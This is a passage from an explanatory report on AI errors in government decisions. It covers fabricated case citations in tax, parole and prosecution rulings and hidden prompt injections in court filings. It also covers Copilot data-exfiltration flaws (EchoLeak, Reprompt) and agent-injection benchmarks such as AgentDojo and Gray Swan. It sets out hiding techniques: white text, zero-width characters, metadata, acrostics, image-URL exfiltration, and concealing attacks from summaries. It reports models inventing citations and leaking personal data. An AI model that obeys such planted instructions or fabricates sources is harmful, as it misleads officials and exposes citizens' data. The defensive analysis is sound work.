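Thyagarajan reports in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* that the officer apologised unconditionally in an affidavit. He said he was still on probation and had made the mistake through inexperience. He had since attended a course on using AI in drafting. The court set aside both the cancellation of the registration and the appeal proceedings, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The ruling came in August 2026, eight months after the registration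 was cancelled.

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because the same court had found similar problems in a commissioner's order a few months earlier, in a case brought by Marhabba Overseas. According to Taxo.online, one of the rulings cited in the order concerned excise classification and refunds and had nothing to do with the company's defence. Another was a Supreme Court decision about manufacturing processes, which the commissioner had attributed to the Gujarat High Court. TaxGuru reports that the judges thought the reasoning looked flawed and deceptive and suspected that the commissioner had used AI-generated citations without reading the judgments. The inference that AI was used is weaker here than in KMG Wires, where three complete judgments were made up. People seldom do that by accident, but a careless person with an old list of cases could misattribute a real ruling.

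In the Faiz case, the state tax department sent instructions to all its deciding officers on 18 August 2026, five days after the court raised the problem. The instructions allow officers to use AI only as an aid. According to Taxo.online (2026), officers must check any judgment, provision, rule or circular that AI finds against an authoritative primary source before relying on it. According to LiveLaw, they must also confirm that a judgment is still good law, reproduce the original paragraph they rely on, and consider the judgments the taxpayer cites.

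Reproducing the paragraph is probably the most valuable of these steps. An officer who looks up the judgment to copy a passage will find nothing if the case is invented, and has a good chance of noticing if a real case is about something else. The step fails if the officer asks the model for the paragraph. Two New York lawyers did something similar in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court questioned their citations, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

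The High Court ordered officers to follow the instructions and said any violation would be contempt of court, which gives the rules more force than most office guidance. But a judge can punish a violation only if someone brings it to court, so enforcement still depends mainly on taxpayers checking the citations they receive.

### Citations in internal documents

Unlike KMG Wires and Faiz Enterprise, Susan Neill-Fraser did not have the citations in front of her. She served 13 years in prison in Tasmania for murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, and was released on parole in October 2022. She maintains that she is innocent, although all her appeals have failed. In December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania barred her from saying this to the media, directly or indirectly. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that in 2025 the board extended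 the ban to other public platforms and to statements made through other people. The board said it wanted to protect Chappell's family and friends from further distress, according to AAP's *Media ban 'frustrates' convicted murderer on parole*.

The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, challenged the ban in April 2025, arguing in *Legal challenge filed against Tasmanian Parole Board’s decision to gag free speech* that it breached the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The challenge revealed an internal document supporting the ban that cited legal authorities that did not exist. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) identifies the board's secretary as the document's author. The board members, who imposed the ban, should have checked the document.

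The state gave up its defence and accepted that the authorities were probably AI hallucinations, so AI use was again inferred. On 15 September 2026 Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the conditions invalid. He held that they had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness, were legally unreasonable and created uncertainty. The uncertainty, at least, has little to do with AI. Because the state conceded, the court did not have to decide whether the board could have justified a similar ban with real law and a fair procedure.

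Neill-Fraser risked losing her parole and spending another seven years in prison if she broke the ban on speaking, according to SmarterArticles, citing the *Guardian*. The government has since ordered a review of the board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the review will cover any use of inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material in the board's work.

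An English case decided the next month also depended on an internal document but had a different outcome. Solicitors for a boy who was 11 at the time of an alleged offence had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to reconsider charging him. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports the case from the High Court's judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote the official record of the decision, which cited a Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, three times. The region's Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record only on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing, and the boy's lawyers then found that *R v J* did not exist.

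The prosecutor said she had meant to cite a real decision from 15 years earlier. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error made no difference to the result, so the prosecution could go on. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The CPS already had strict rules on AI, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Guardian*'s report. They forbid staff to use AI for legal decisions and require a person to check its output. But someone who reads an AI answer at the top of a search page may not think of that as using AI. The CPS has since reminded its staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources, a rule that applies however they came across a case.

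The judges in the boy's case had good reason to ask whether the error mattered, since a decision can be right on other grounds. But under this test, an office can rely on a case that doesn't exist and still have its decision stand. The person affected may then gain nothing from finding the error.

### Briefs and evidence from the state's side

Government lawyers have made the same mistakes in court. In *Delano v. Wright County* (2025), a Minnesota property tax dispute, the county's brief cited five cases that do not exist. The court expressly found that AI had generated them, a finding most courts have been unable to make. It held that the lawyer who signed the brief had broken the rule on checking court filings. It imposed no sanction but referred the matter to the state board that disciplines lawyers. In England, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions*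 (2026) reported in July that the CPS had cited two invented cases in written submissions to the High Court. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) therefore treated the boy's case as a repeat.

Some errors are harder to spot because the cited case is real, as in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The government's lawyer cited *Dow AgroSciences*, an appeals court decision, to support keeping evidence out. The brief said the appeals court had rejected additional evidence where the issues were legal rather than technical. According to the judge, the opinion contains no such statement, and the cited pages are not about that question. The brief's citation of *Sierra Club*, also a real case, had similar problems. A program that only checks whether cases exist would not have flagged either citation.

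AI can also affect the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would get the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The interviews were real, but a court reads such a statement as the witness's own account, and the officer had asked the model to write it to sway the judge.

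### Policies and reports

When the law requires evidence, an invented study can be as useful to an official as an invented judgment. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring applicants for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how the body works when healthy. By law, three quarters of the grant programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous studies have found effective. Yet HHS wrote in its notice that the country had almost no educational standards for body literacy.

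The notices cited seven studies to support it. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the local governments and charities that sued, looked them all up. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she found that two of the articles do not exist. Three had real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles were close to those of articles the same authors had published elsewhere. She found the real articles, and they did not support the claims. HHS had cited one of them on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but it was about infection rates in adults with several partners. Nobody challenged the other two citations.

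Judge Christopher Cooper wrote on 19 August 2026 that studies which appear not to exist, or not to support the point, are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is an inference from the pattern of errors, but the headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) presents AI use as fact. If a model did write the citations, the case fits Naboulsi's finding that asking trained models for citations makes them invent more, since HHS needed support for a claim that had little.

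Press accounts of the ruling differ in emphasis. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) emphasises that it protects local programmes, while *Judge Lets Trump Admin Defund Planned Parenthood’s Sex Ed Programs for Now* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion site, emphasises that cuts to existing grants stand. The ruling stops HHS from applying the new criteria to future grants but does not restore money that grantees had already lost. The citations were only part of the case, because the judge held that an agency may not impose conditions that Congress did not intend, even if its citations are accurate.

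Governments can also receive invented sources from the consultants they pay. Australia's government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a 2025 review of its system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review contained references to nonexistent studies and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and it repaid part of the fee. The government department said that the recommendations still stood. In 2026 South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists found invented sources in its reference list, which he thought most likely came from unchecked AI output. Outsiders rather than litigants found the errors in both documents, perhaps because neither document took anything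 from a particular citizen.

### Who found the errors

| Case | Who wrote the document | Who else could have caught the error | Who found it | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMG Wires | Tax officer | Not known | Taxpayer's side | Court inferred it |
| Faiz Enterprise | Tax officer on probation | Appeal authority | Lawyers in court | Officer admitted it |
| Neill-Fraser | Parole board's secretary | Board members | Her lawyers | State accepted it as likely |
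| *R (LYC)* | Senior prosecutor | Chief Crown Prosecutor | Boy's lawyers | *Guardian* reported it |
| US health department | Not known | Officials who issued the notices | Opposing lawyer | Judge inferred it |
| Deloitte's welfare report | Consultants | Government department | Outside academic | Firm disclosed it |
| South Africa's AI policy | Not known | Communications ministry | Journalists | Minister inferred it |

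The office's own checks did not find the error in any of these cases. Such checks may have caught errors elsewhere, since a court never sees an invented ruling that an officer deletes from a draft. But a second signature is not enough, as a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed one of these decisions and a whole board adopted another. Experiments with staff help explain why reviewers miss such errors.

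### What the trackers count

The largest list of court cases is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material and if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

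Few of the entries concern officials or judges. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only about 20 named neither, and these included expert witnesses as well as judges and prosecutors. The split between litigants and lawyers was similar in June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60 to 40. The lawyers' group includes government lawyers, so the remaining 20 or so cases are not a full count of errors by the state. That small number seems to be growing, since Stanford CIS found no entries for prosecutors when it analysed the American cases in 2025.

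Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a list of AI hallucination cases in the United Kingdom, which had 101 entries by early November. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases* (2026) classifies 64 percent of the first 100 entries as involving people representing themselves, 18 percent as involving lawyers, and 18 percent as other, mixed or unclear. There is no separate category for officials. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. According to Counsel, the magazine of the English bar, he keeps separate trackers for governments that may have relied on hallucinations and for judges' use of AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for any problem with AI tools and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026.

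Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the recent counts will probably rise as he finds more decisions from those quarters. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave the total as 712 around the end of 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly counts from his November 2026 total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, so he must have added more than 200 of those later. The counts may also have fallen partly because errors shifted from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which opponents are less likely to notice.

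### Why the counts give no error rate

An error rate is the number of faulty decisions divided by the number of decisions that a model helped to write. Nobody publishes the total number of decisions written with a model's help, and the trackers do not supply the number of faulty ones. They list an invented citation only after someone contests the decision, someone looks up the citation, and a court mentions the problem in a public ruling. The table follows two imaginary tax offices through these three stages.

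| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions written with AI | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 10% |
| Decisions with an invented citation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Taxpayer contests the decision (2%) | 20 | 20 |
| Someone looks up the citation (half) | 10 | 10 |
| Published ruling mentions it (30%) | 3 | 3 |

Office B is ten times as unreliable, but each office adds three cases to the list. The count would also rise if taxpayers checked more often, even if neither office made more errors.

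The chance of passing each stage also varies with the person and the kind of document. KMG Wires had nearly ₹25 crore of additional income at stake and could afford a High Court case. The caterer with the van might reasonably pay up. Lee notes that many lower-court rulings are never published, and small disputes tend to end in those courts. Official decisions are also less likely than court filings to be read critically. A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent who gains by finding a mistake in it, while most tax decisions go to someone without a lawyer, and a parole board's internal memo may never leave the board. Officials' small share of the cases in the trackers is therefore weak evidence that they make fewer such errors than lawyers.

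This is also why Charlotin and Lee, who know these lists best, can disagree about what they mean. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Lee had expected better technology to end the problem by now and still considers it significant. A few thousand cases are a small share of the world's court filings, but nobody knows how many more went unnoticed. Laboratory tests can measure an error rate because the number of questions is known, but those questions are not real decisions.

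An office could, with modest effort, estimate how often its AI-assisted decisions cite invented law by drawing 500 of them at random and looking up every citation. If it found no invented citations, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of such decisions contained one. It would first need a record of which decisions a model had helped to write. In KMG Wires, the department did not tell the court where the three invented judgments had come from.

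## Reported incidents of hidden instructions and leaked data

A hidden instruction may leave no visible trace in the document or the decision, whereas a taxpayer can discover that a ruling is invented by looking it up. The public record of attempts against government bodies is short, and much of it comes from Brazil. Many courts there use language models, and in 2026 judges began fining lawyers for trying to manipulate the models.

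### The Parauapebas case

The best-documented attempt was in an ordinary labour claim in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. Lerer reports in *When Text Became a Weapon* that a worker claimed R$842,500.87 for three years of unregistered employment. The employer never filed a defence or came to the hearing. The two lawyers who signed the worker's petition had added a sentence in white type on a white background, instructing any AI system that read it to treat the claim leniently.

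Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI tool that the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul built and the national council for labour courts later adopted. The Parauapebas court had permission to use it. The hidden sentence suited a defence lawyer's chatbot better than Galileu, since defendants are the ones who contest petitions. But Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior concluded in the ruling that it could also have led Galileu to write a slanted draft judgment, according to *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* by Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino. Nobody wrote a defence, so Galileu was the only tool the sentence could still have affected.

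On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers jointly 10 percent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, puts this at roughly US$16,000. The law allowed up to 20 percent. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar, explains that the judge weighed how serious the conduct was and the need to deter others against the lack of actual harm. The judge also reported the lawyers to the state bar and to the labour court's disciplinary office. The worker paid none of the fine, because clients do not draft petitions, and he won part of his claim.

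Brazilian procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar. The judge set that protection aside because, in his or her view, it exists for legitimate advocacy and does not cover sabotage of the court. Ramos Neto and colleagues consider this a strained use of rules written before such attacks existed. The judge also held that the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the petition, whether or not the instruction worked. This rule is practical because, to prove an effect, a court would have to show what the model would have written without the hidden sentence.

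### Who noticed the text

Published accounts disagree about whether software or a person found the sentence. AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces a notice from the court that built the tool. According to the notice, Galileu detected the text, showed the user a prominent alert and excluded the text from processing, and the judge then examined it himself. Sagin instead writes that the court noticed formal anomalies while analysing the petition. Gilberto Batista Santos, in CONPEDI's volume of conference papers *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2026), also credits the court and adds that the sentence became visible only after the font colour was changed. Lerer writes that a court clerk made that change.

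The ruling supports the account that the tool detected the text first. According to its third page, which Ramos Neto and colleagues cite, the text was discovered while the court was processing the petition through Galileu. Zeller, who worked from a translation of the ruling, also writes that the system identified the text during the judge's review and that changing the colour then made it readable. This reading resolves most of the disagreement, because the Portuguese word *juízo*, which Sagin and Santos use, means the court as an institution and can include a judge working with software. The claim that Galileu also blocked the text comes from the tool's developer, which has an interest in presenting it as effective.

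OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará*, an AI-written entry in an international database, makes a more serious error about the case. It describes the court's tool as "intentionally misled", although the attack failed. Anyone who used the entry to count successful attacks would include this one.

The order of discovery matters because other courts may not have a tool that raises an alert. Sagin warns lawyers not to assume that court systems filter out hidden text, since the public documentation mostly describes other protections. LexIA, the Mato Grosso state court's tool, relies mainly on human review, activity logs and staff training, so the same petition might have gone unnoticed there.

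Sagin also explains that white type works because most AI systems extract the characters stored in a PDF, whatever their colour, instead of reading the page as an image. A reader can see the same text by copying the whole document into a plain text editor, where the white type turns black. However, white type does not survive printing and scanning, and text recognition will not pick it up from an image of the page. The caterer's white line would therefore reach the model in a PDF she made on a computer, but not in a scan of a printed letter.

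### Later cases in Brazil

In June 2026, a state judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The lawyer asked an appeal judge to suspend the penalty, but the judge refused, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026).

A labour court in Bahia punished a lawyer from Salvador soon afterwards. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) credits Galileu with detecting the hidden text in that case too. This entry is also AI-generated, so its account of the detection may be unreliable, given the error about Parauapebas.

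By September, hidden instructions had become an issue at Brazil's Supreme Court. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reported that Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes had voted to fine a lawyer in the court's first such case. The lawyer admitted using the tactic and attributed it to anguish. Zanin denied using AI to write his votes. If that is true, there was no AI for the instruction to influence when he wrote them. On 1 October, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reported that Moraes had fined a lawyer registered in Minas Gerais R$5,000. The lawyer was defending one of the people accused over the attacks on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023.

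The largest of these fines is almost 17 times the smallest. The court in Parauapebas based its fine on the value of the claim, so the lawyers would have paid much less for hiding the same instruction in a small claim. Fines set this way may not deter a lawyer who files many small claims from one template, especially if most courts never find the hidden text.

### What Brazilian courts tell judges to do

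The National Council of Justice, which oversees most of Brazil's courts, issued its main rules on AI in March 2025 as Resolution 615. AI may only assist a judge, who must review its output critically and remains fully responsible for the decision. The resolution also requires security, transparency and auditable records. It sets general duties but no procedure for handling hidden instructions, and Ramos Neto and colleagues point out that Brazil has no national protocol against prompt injection.

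State courts have been writing their own guidance. Sagin describes a 2025 note from Rondônia that recommends detailed logs, conversion of documents to plain text, and tests for weaknesses before a court adopts a tool. CIJMG, an advisory centre in the Minas Gerais courts, published the fullest guidance, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), on 5 May, a week before the Parauapebas ruling.

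The Minas Gerais note separates careless use of AI, such as an unchecked invented citation, from injection, which is always deliberate. Judges may fine a party for injection and report the matter to the bar and to prosecutors. The note suggests that a judge first ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, because the fine for offending the dignity of the court requires a prior warning. It also proposes that the state court look into filters that remove hidden text and metadata, and a second model that checks the output of the first.

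It sensibly advises judges to use a model day to day only for limited tasks, such as summarizing or searching for information, and never to ask it to weigh evidence or decide the merits. An injected instruction can do less damage to a summary than to a full draft judgment, but it can still do harm, for example by making the summary leave out the other side's best argument.

But the note then offers a model prompt that breaks this rule. Judges can paste it in to make an AI system ignore instructions in the parties' documents and report any that it finds. If the system finds any, the prompt also tells it to draft a section that condemns the party, sets the fine at the legal maximum and orders referrals to the bar and prosecutors. Whether a party acted in bad faith is the sort of question that the note reserves for the judge. The hidden text might have come from a template or someone else's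 attachment, or an opponent might have planted it to get the party fined.

The prompt also instructs the system to report whether it obeyed the hidden command. That report is unreliable because a model that has followed an attacker's instruction may not disclose it. Like other warnings in a model's context, the prompt may lower the risk but cannot eliminate it.

In July the courts of Acre nonetheless adopted the Minas Gerais note, along with a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection, in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

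### The Connecticut case

A man suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer hid instructions in a filing, in white 3-point type. Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) reports that he instructed any AI model reading the document to side with him. The attempt could not have worked, because the court used no AI. Strange white gaps in the text revealed the instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he hid more instructions after he was caught.

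The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the man's right to file electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). Having to file on paper also prevents him from repeating the trick, because white text does not show up when printed.

*The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, treats the case as the first of its kind in the country. *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026), from the Pará news site DOL, reports that the Brazilian precedent, the Parauapebas ruling, influenced an American case.

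The Connecticut case shows that an attacker may need only a word processor. The plaintiff had little or no legal training, had no access to the court's systems and didn't know whether the court used AI. Avoiding AI can make such attempts harmless to a court, but it doesn't prevent them. Staff still have to deal with the filing, and the opposing lawyers may be using a chatbot even if the judge is not.

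### Flaws that could leak personal data

The people behind the court filings wanted a favourable decision, but attackers can also use injections to steal data. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that many British departments now use. Researchers at Aim Security found it and published their findings in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

Copilot answers an employee's questions partly by retrieving passages from that person's emails and files. The researchers showed that an outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, worded so that Microsoft's injection filter did not recognise them. The employee did not have to click on anything. If they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email alongside confidential material. The instructions could then cause Copilot to send some of that material to the attacker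 in the web address of an image.

EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and there is no known theft. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, but an office that used Copilot in early 2025 would have found it hard to check this for itself, because the attack left the employee with an ordinary-looking answer and Microsoft ran the service. Microsoft also made the repair on its side, so customers had nothing to install. An office therefore depends on its supplier both to close such a hole and to find out whether anyone used it.

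In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a related weakness that it called Reprompt. A link to the genuine Copilot site could carry instructions in its web address, and one click could start sending the user's data to an attacker. This was again a demonstration, and Microsoft fixed the weakness. It affected the consumer version of Copilot, not the Microsoft 365 version that organisations buy. The main danger for a government would have been an official using a personal account for work.

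With both flaws the user would have been the victim, unlike in the jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat, where the user was the attacker.

### Leaks without an attacker

Some of the exposures that most resemble these attacks involved no hidden instructions. Early in 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had been summarising emails in users' drafts and sent folders even when the emails had a confidentiality label that should have prevented this. The cause was an error in Microsoft's code. England's National Health Service was among the organisations that alerted staff to the problem. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they were not already entitled to see, and the health service said no patient information had been exposed.

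This was therefore an access fault in live use, with no known theft. It still matters to a tax office, which may use such labels to keep certain files away from AI altogether. Microsoft could correct the error and test that the label now worked in Copilot, but prompt injection has no comparable fix.

People can also expose data by putting it into a chatbot. In October 2025 the Australian state of New South Wales disclosed that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet about applicants to a flood recovery programme to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet contained personal details of up to 3,000 people, including some health information. The state had no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data, but the information had left its control. No one has established that this happened to any organisation's data through EchoLeak.

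| Event | Hidden instruction? | What it was | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas petition | Yes | Attempt | Tool raised an alert |
| Connecticut filing | Yes | Attempt | None, as the court used no AI |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Researchers' demonstration | No known theft |
| Reprompt | Yes, in a link | Researchers' demonstration | No known theft |
| Copilot and labelled emails | No | Access fault in live use | Copilot summarised emails it should have skipped |
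| New South Wales spreadsheet | No | Upload by a contractor | Personal data left the state's control |

A government would learn little about injection by grouping all six cases as "AI data incidents". A person with a spreadsheet caused the most concrete loss of control over personal data, and the real attackers who used hidden text stole no data.

### Attempts that nobody noticed

No attack in the reported court cases is known to have changed a decision. This is only weak evidence that such attacks fail, because a successful one would probably go unreported.

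Suppose a hundred petitions with hidden instructions reach a court that uses AI to summarize filings. The tool may flag some of them, and those can lead to a fine and a news story. For the others, the model may ignore the instruction and write a normal summary, or follow it and write a slanted summary that looks normal. In both cases, the judge sees a plausible summary and no alert, so nobody learns of the attempt. Reported cases therefore cannot show how many attempts there were or what share worked.

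The reported incidents also over-represent crude methods. White text is the easiest trick to find, since copying and pasting exposes it. The Minas Gerais note lists others, including zero-width characters, instructions in a file's metadata, and acronyms formed by the first letters of paragraphs. An instruction can even be visible, in an image caption or at the end of a very long attachment that nobody finishes, and a filter for hidden text would miss it.

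Ramos Neto and colleagues argue that undetected injections are the more serious problem for this reason. In their view, a successful injection proves that the judge accepted the model's output uncritically and so broke the duty of human supervision in Resolution 615. They are right that the lawyer who hid the text is not the only one responsible. But even a careful judge can't see what a summary omits without also reading the petition. If the duty requires reading every petition in full, the summary saves little time, but under a weaker duty a judge could comply with the resolution and still miss a successful attack.

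Courts could learn more about hidden instructions by auditing their stored documents. Sagin cites official figures from 2023 that put about 3.6 billion court documents in Codex, the national repository, and suggests that any audit would easily find hidden text there. It may be harder than Sagin suggests, because Codex stores plain text, where a sentence originally in white type looks like any other. An auditor would have to search for phrases addressed to AI systems or go back to the original files.

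With the originals, an auditor could extract the stored text of each petition, run text recognition on an image of the same pages, and compare the two. Words that appear only in the stored text are invisible to a human reader. Doing this for a random sample of petitions would let the court estimate how common hidden instructions are. The comparison would not find instructions in visible text or show whether any of the hidden ones worked.

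To check whether any of the hidden instructions worked, the court would have to run its tool several times on each suspect petition, both with and without the instruction, and compare the drafts. It would also need a record of which model and system prompt it used at the time, which is a good reason to keep the detailed logs that Rondônia recommended in 2025.

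## Experiments with prompt injection against agents that handle personal data

A court that finds instructions hidden in white type in one petition can't tell how many other such petitions it has missed. Researchers avoid this problem by planting the instructions themselves and checking whether the model followed them. Most of their experiments test agents, which are models that can use tools.

### How the experiments work

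*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework that became a standard for these tests. It simulates a workplace chat system, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office with email, a calendar and shared files. The data is invented, but the agent has tools that read and change it.

To run a test in the simulated bank, the researchers give the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and choose a goal for an imaginary attacker, such as receiving as much money as possible. They plant an instruction that serves the attacker's goal in text that the agent has to read and that an outsider could plausibly have written. A short program then checks the accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. The researchers did not use a second language model as the judge because the planted instruction might fool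 it too.

The bank setting has 16 tasks and nine attacker goals, which makes 144 pairs. All four settings together had 97 tasks and 629 pairs in 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at over 900 pairs.

Debenedetti and colleagues report three scores: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. An office needs all three, because an agent that refuses every task would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. An agent can also look safe because it lacks skill. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. AgentDojo therefore also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the model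 can't do it even when the user asks, its failure under attack doesn't show that it resisted.

The models of 2024 completed less than 66 percent of the tasks without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25 percent of pairs. Success rates varied widely between attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the workplace chat succeeded 92 percent of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read there. In the travel agency, no attack got the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did one of the two, which counted as a failed attack. A tax office would consider an attack successful if the agent emailed a record to the attacker, even if it did nothing else the attacker wanted.

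### Which personal data leaked

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) adapted the simulated bank to study a risk closer to the one a tax office faces. The data stolen in AgentDojo's original attacks came from material that the attacker could already tamper with, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues instead targeted data that the agent had seen earlier in its task. In a tax office, an agent might open the caterer's tax record, then read her letter and find an instruction to send the record somewhere else.

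The researchers paired the bank's 16 tasks with four planted instructions and tested six models, all now several generations old. The instructions asked for different combinations of the customer's account balance, address and password. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked any of these items. Attacks succeeded around 20 percent of the time against most models, but the rate reached 40 percent against Meta's Llama 4.

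The success of the attacks depended heavily on the type of data requested. The instruction that left out the password was the most effective, succeeding 93 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 percent against Llama 4. The instruction that asked only for the password failed every time against every model except Llama 4. When an instruction asked for the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 19 percent of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5 percent, while the other four models never did. When an instruction asked for the password and two other items, four of the six models leaked some passwords.

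Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training probably taught the models to protect passwords. A wider test that included passport and social security numbers showed a similar pattern. In a tax office, the caterer's taxpayer number may get some of this protection, but most of her file consists of her income, address and marital status, which look like ordinary information.

The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded more often when the user had asked for account information or profile changes than when the user had asked for a payment. They argue that looking up personal data and passing it on resembles what the attacker wants, so the planted instruction fits the task. Much office work involves the same steps, including summarising a taxpayer's record for a colleague.

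The attacks also lowered most models' completion rates on legitimate tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points, so a hidden instruction can delay a case even if it leaks nothing. The study cost about $170 in model fees, so an office could afford to repeat it with its own forms and tools, using invented taxpayers.

### Public competitions

Determined people may find attacks that a fixed list of planted instructions misses. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan let almost 2,000 people attack 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute helped sponsor the competition and coordinated the judging with its American counterpart. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts across 44 simulated deployments, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. In one example, a user got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's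 records. No model withstood all the attacks, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

| Attacker's aim | Instruction typed by the user | Instruction hidden in outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All aims | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are shares of user sessions, which is probably why they are higher than the rate of about 3 percent (62,000 out of 1.8 million). Participants chose their own targets, so the comparison between the columns is not controlled. Still, a gap this large suggests that an office should worry more about the documents its agents read than about what people type into a chat window.

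*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, which added a requirement in most scenarios that the agent's final reply give no sign of the attack. This matters to anyone who signs off an agent's work. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary. In a tax office, the same attack could keep a taxpayer's objection off an officer's list.

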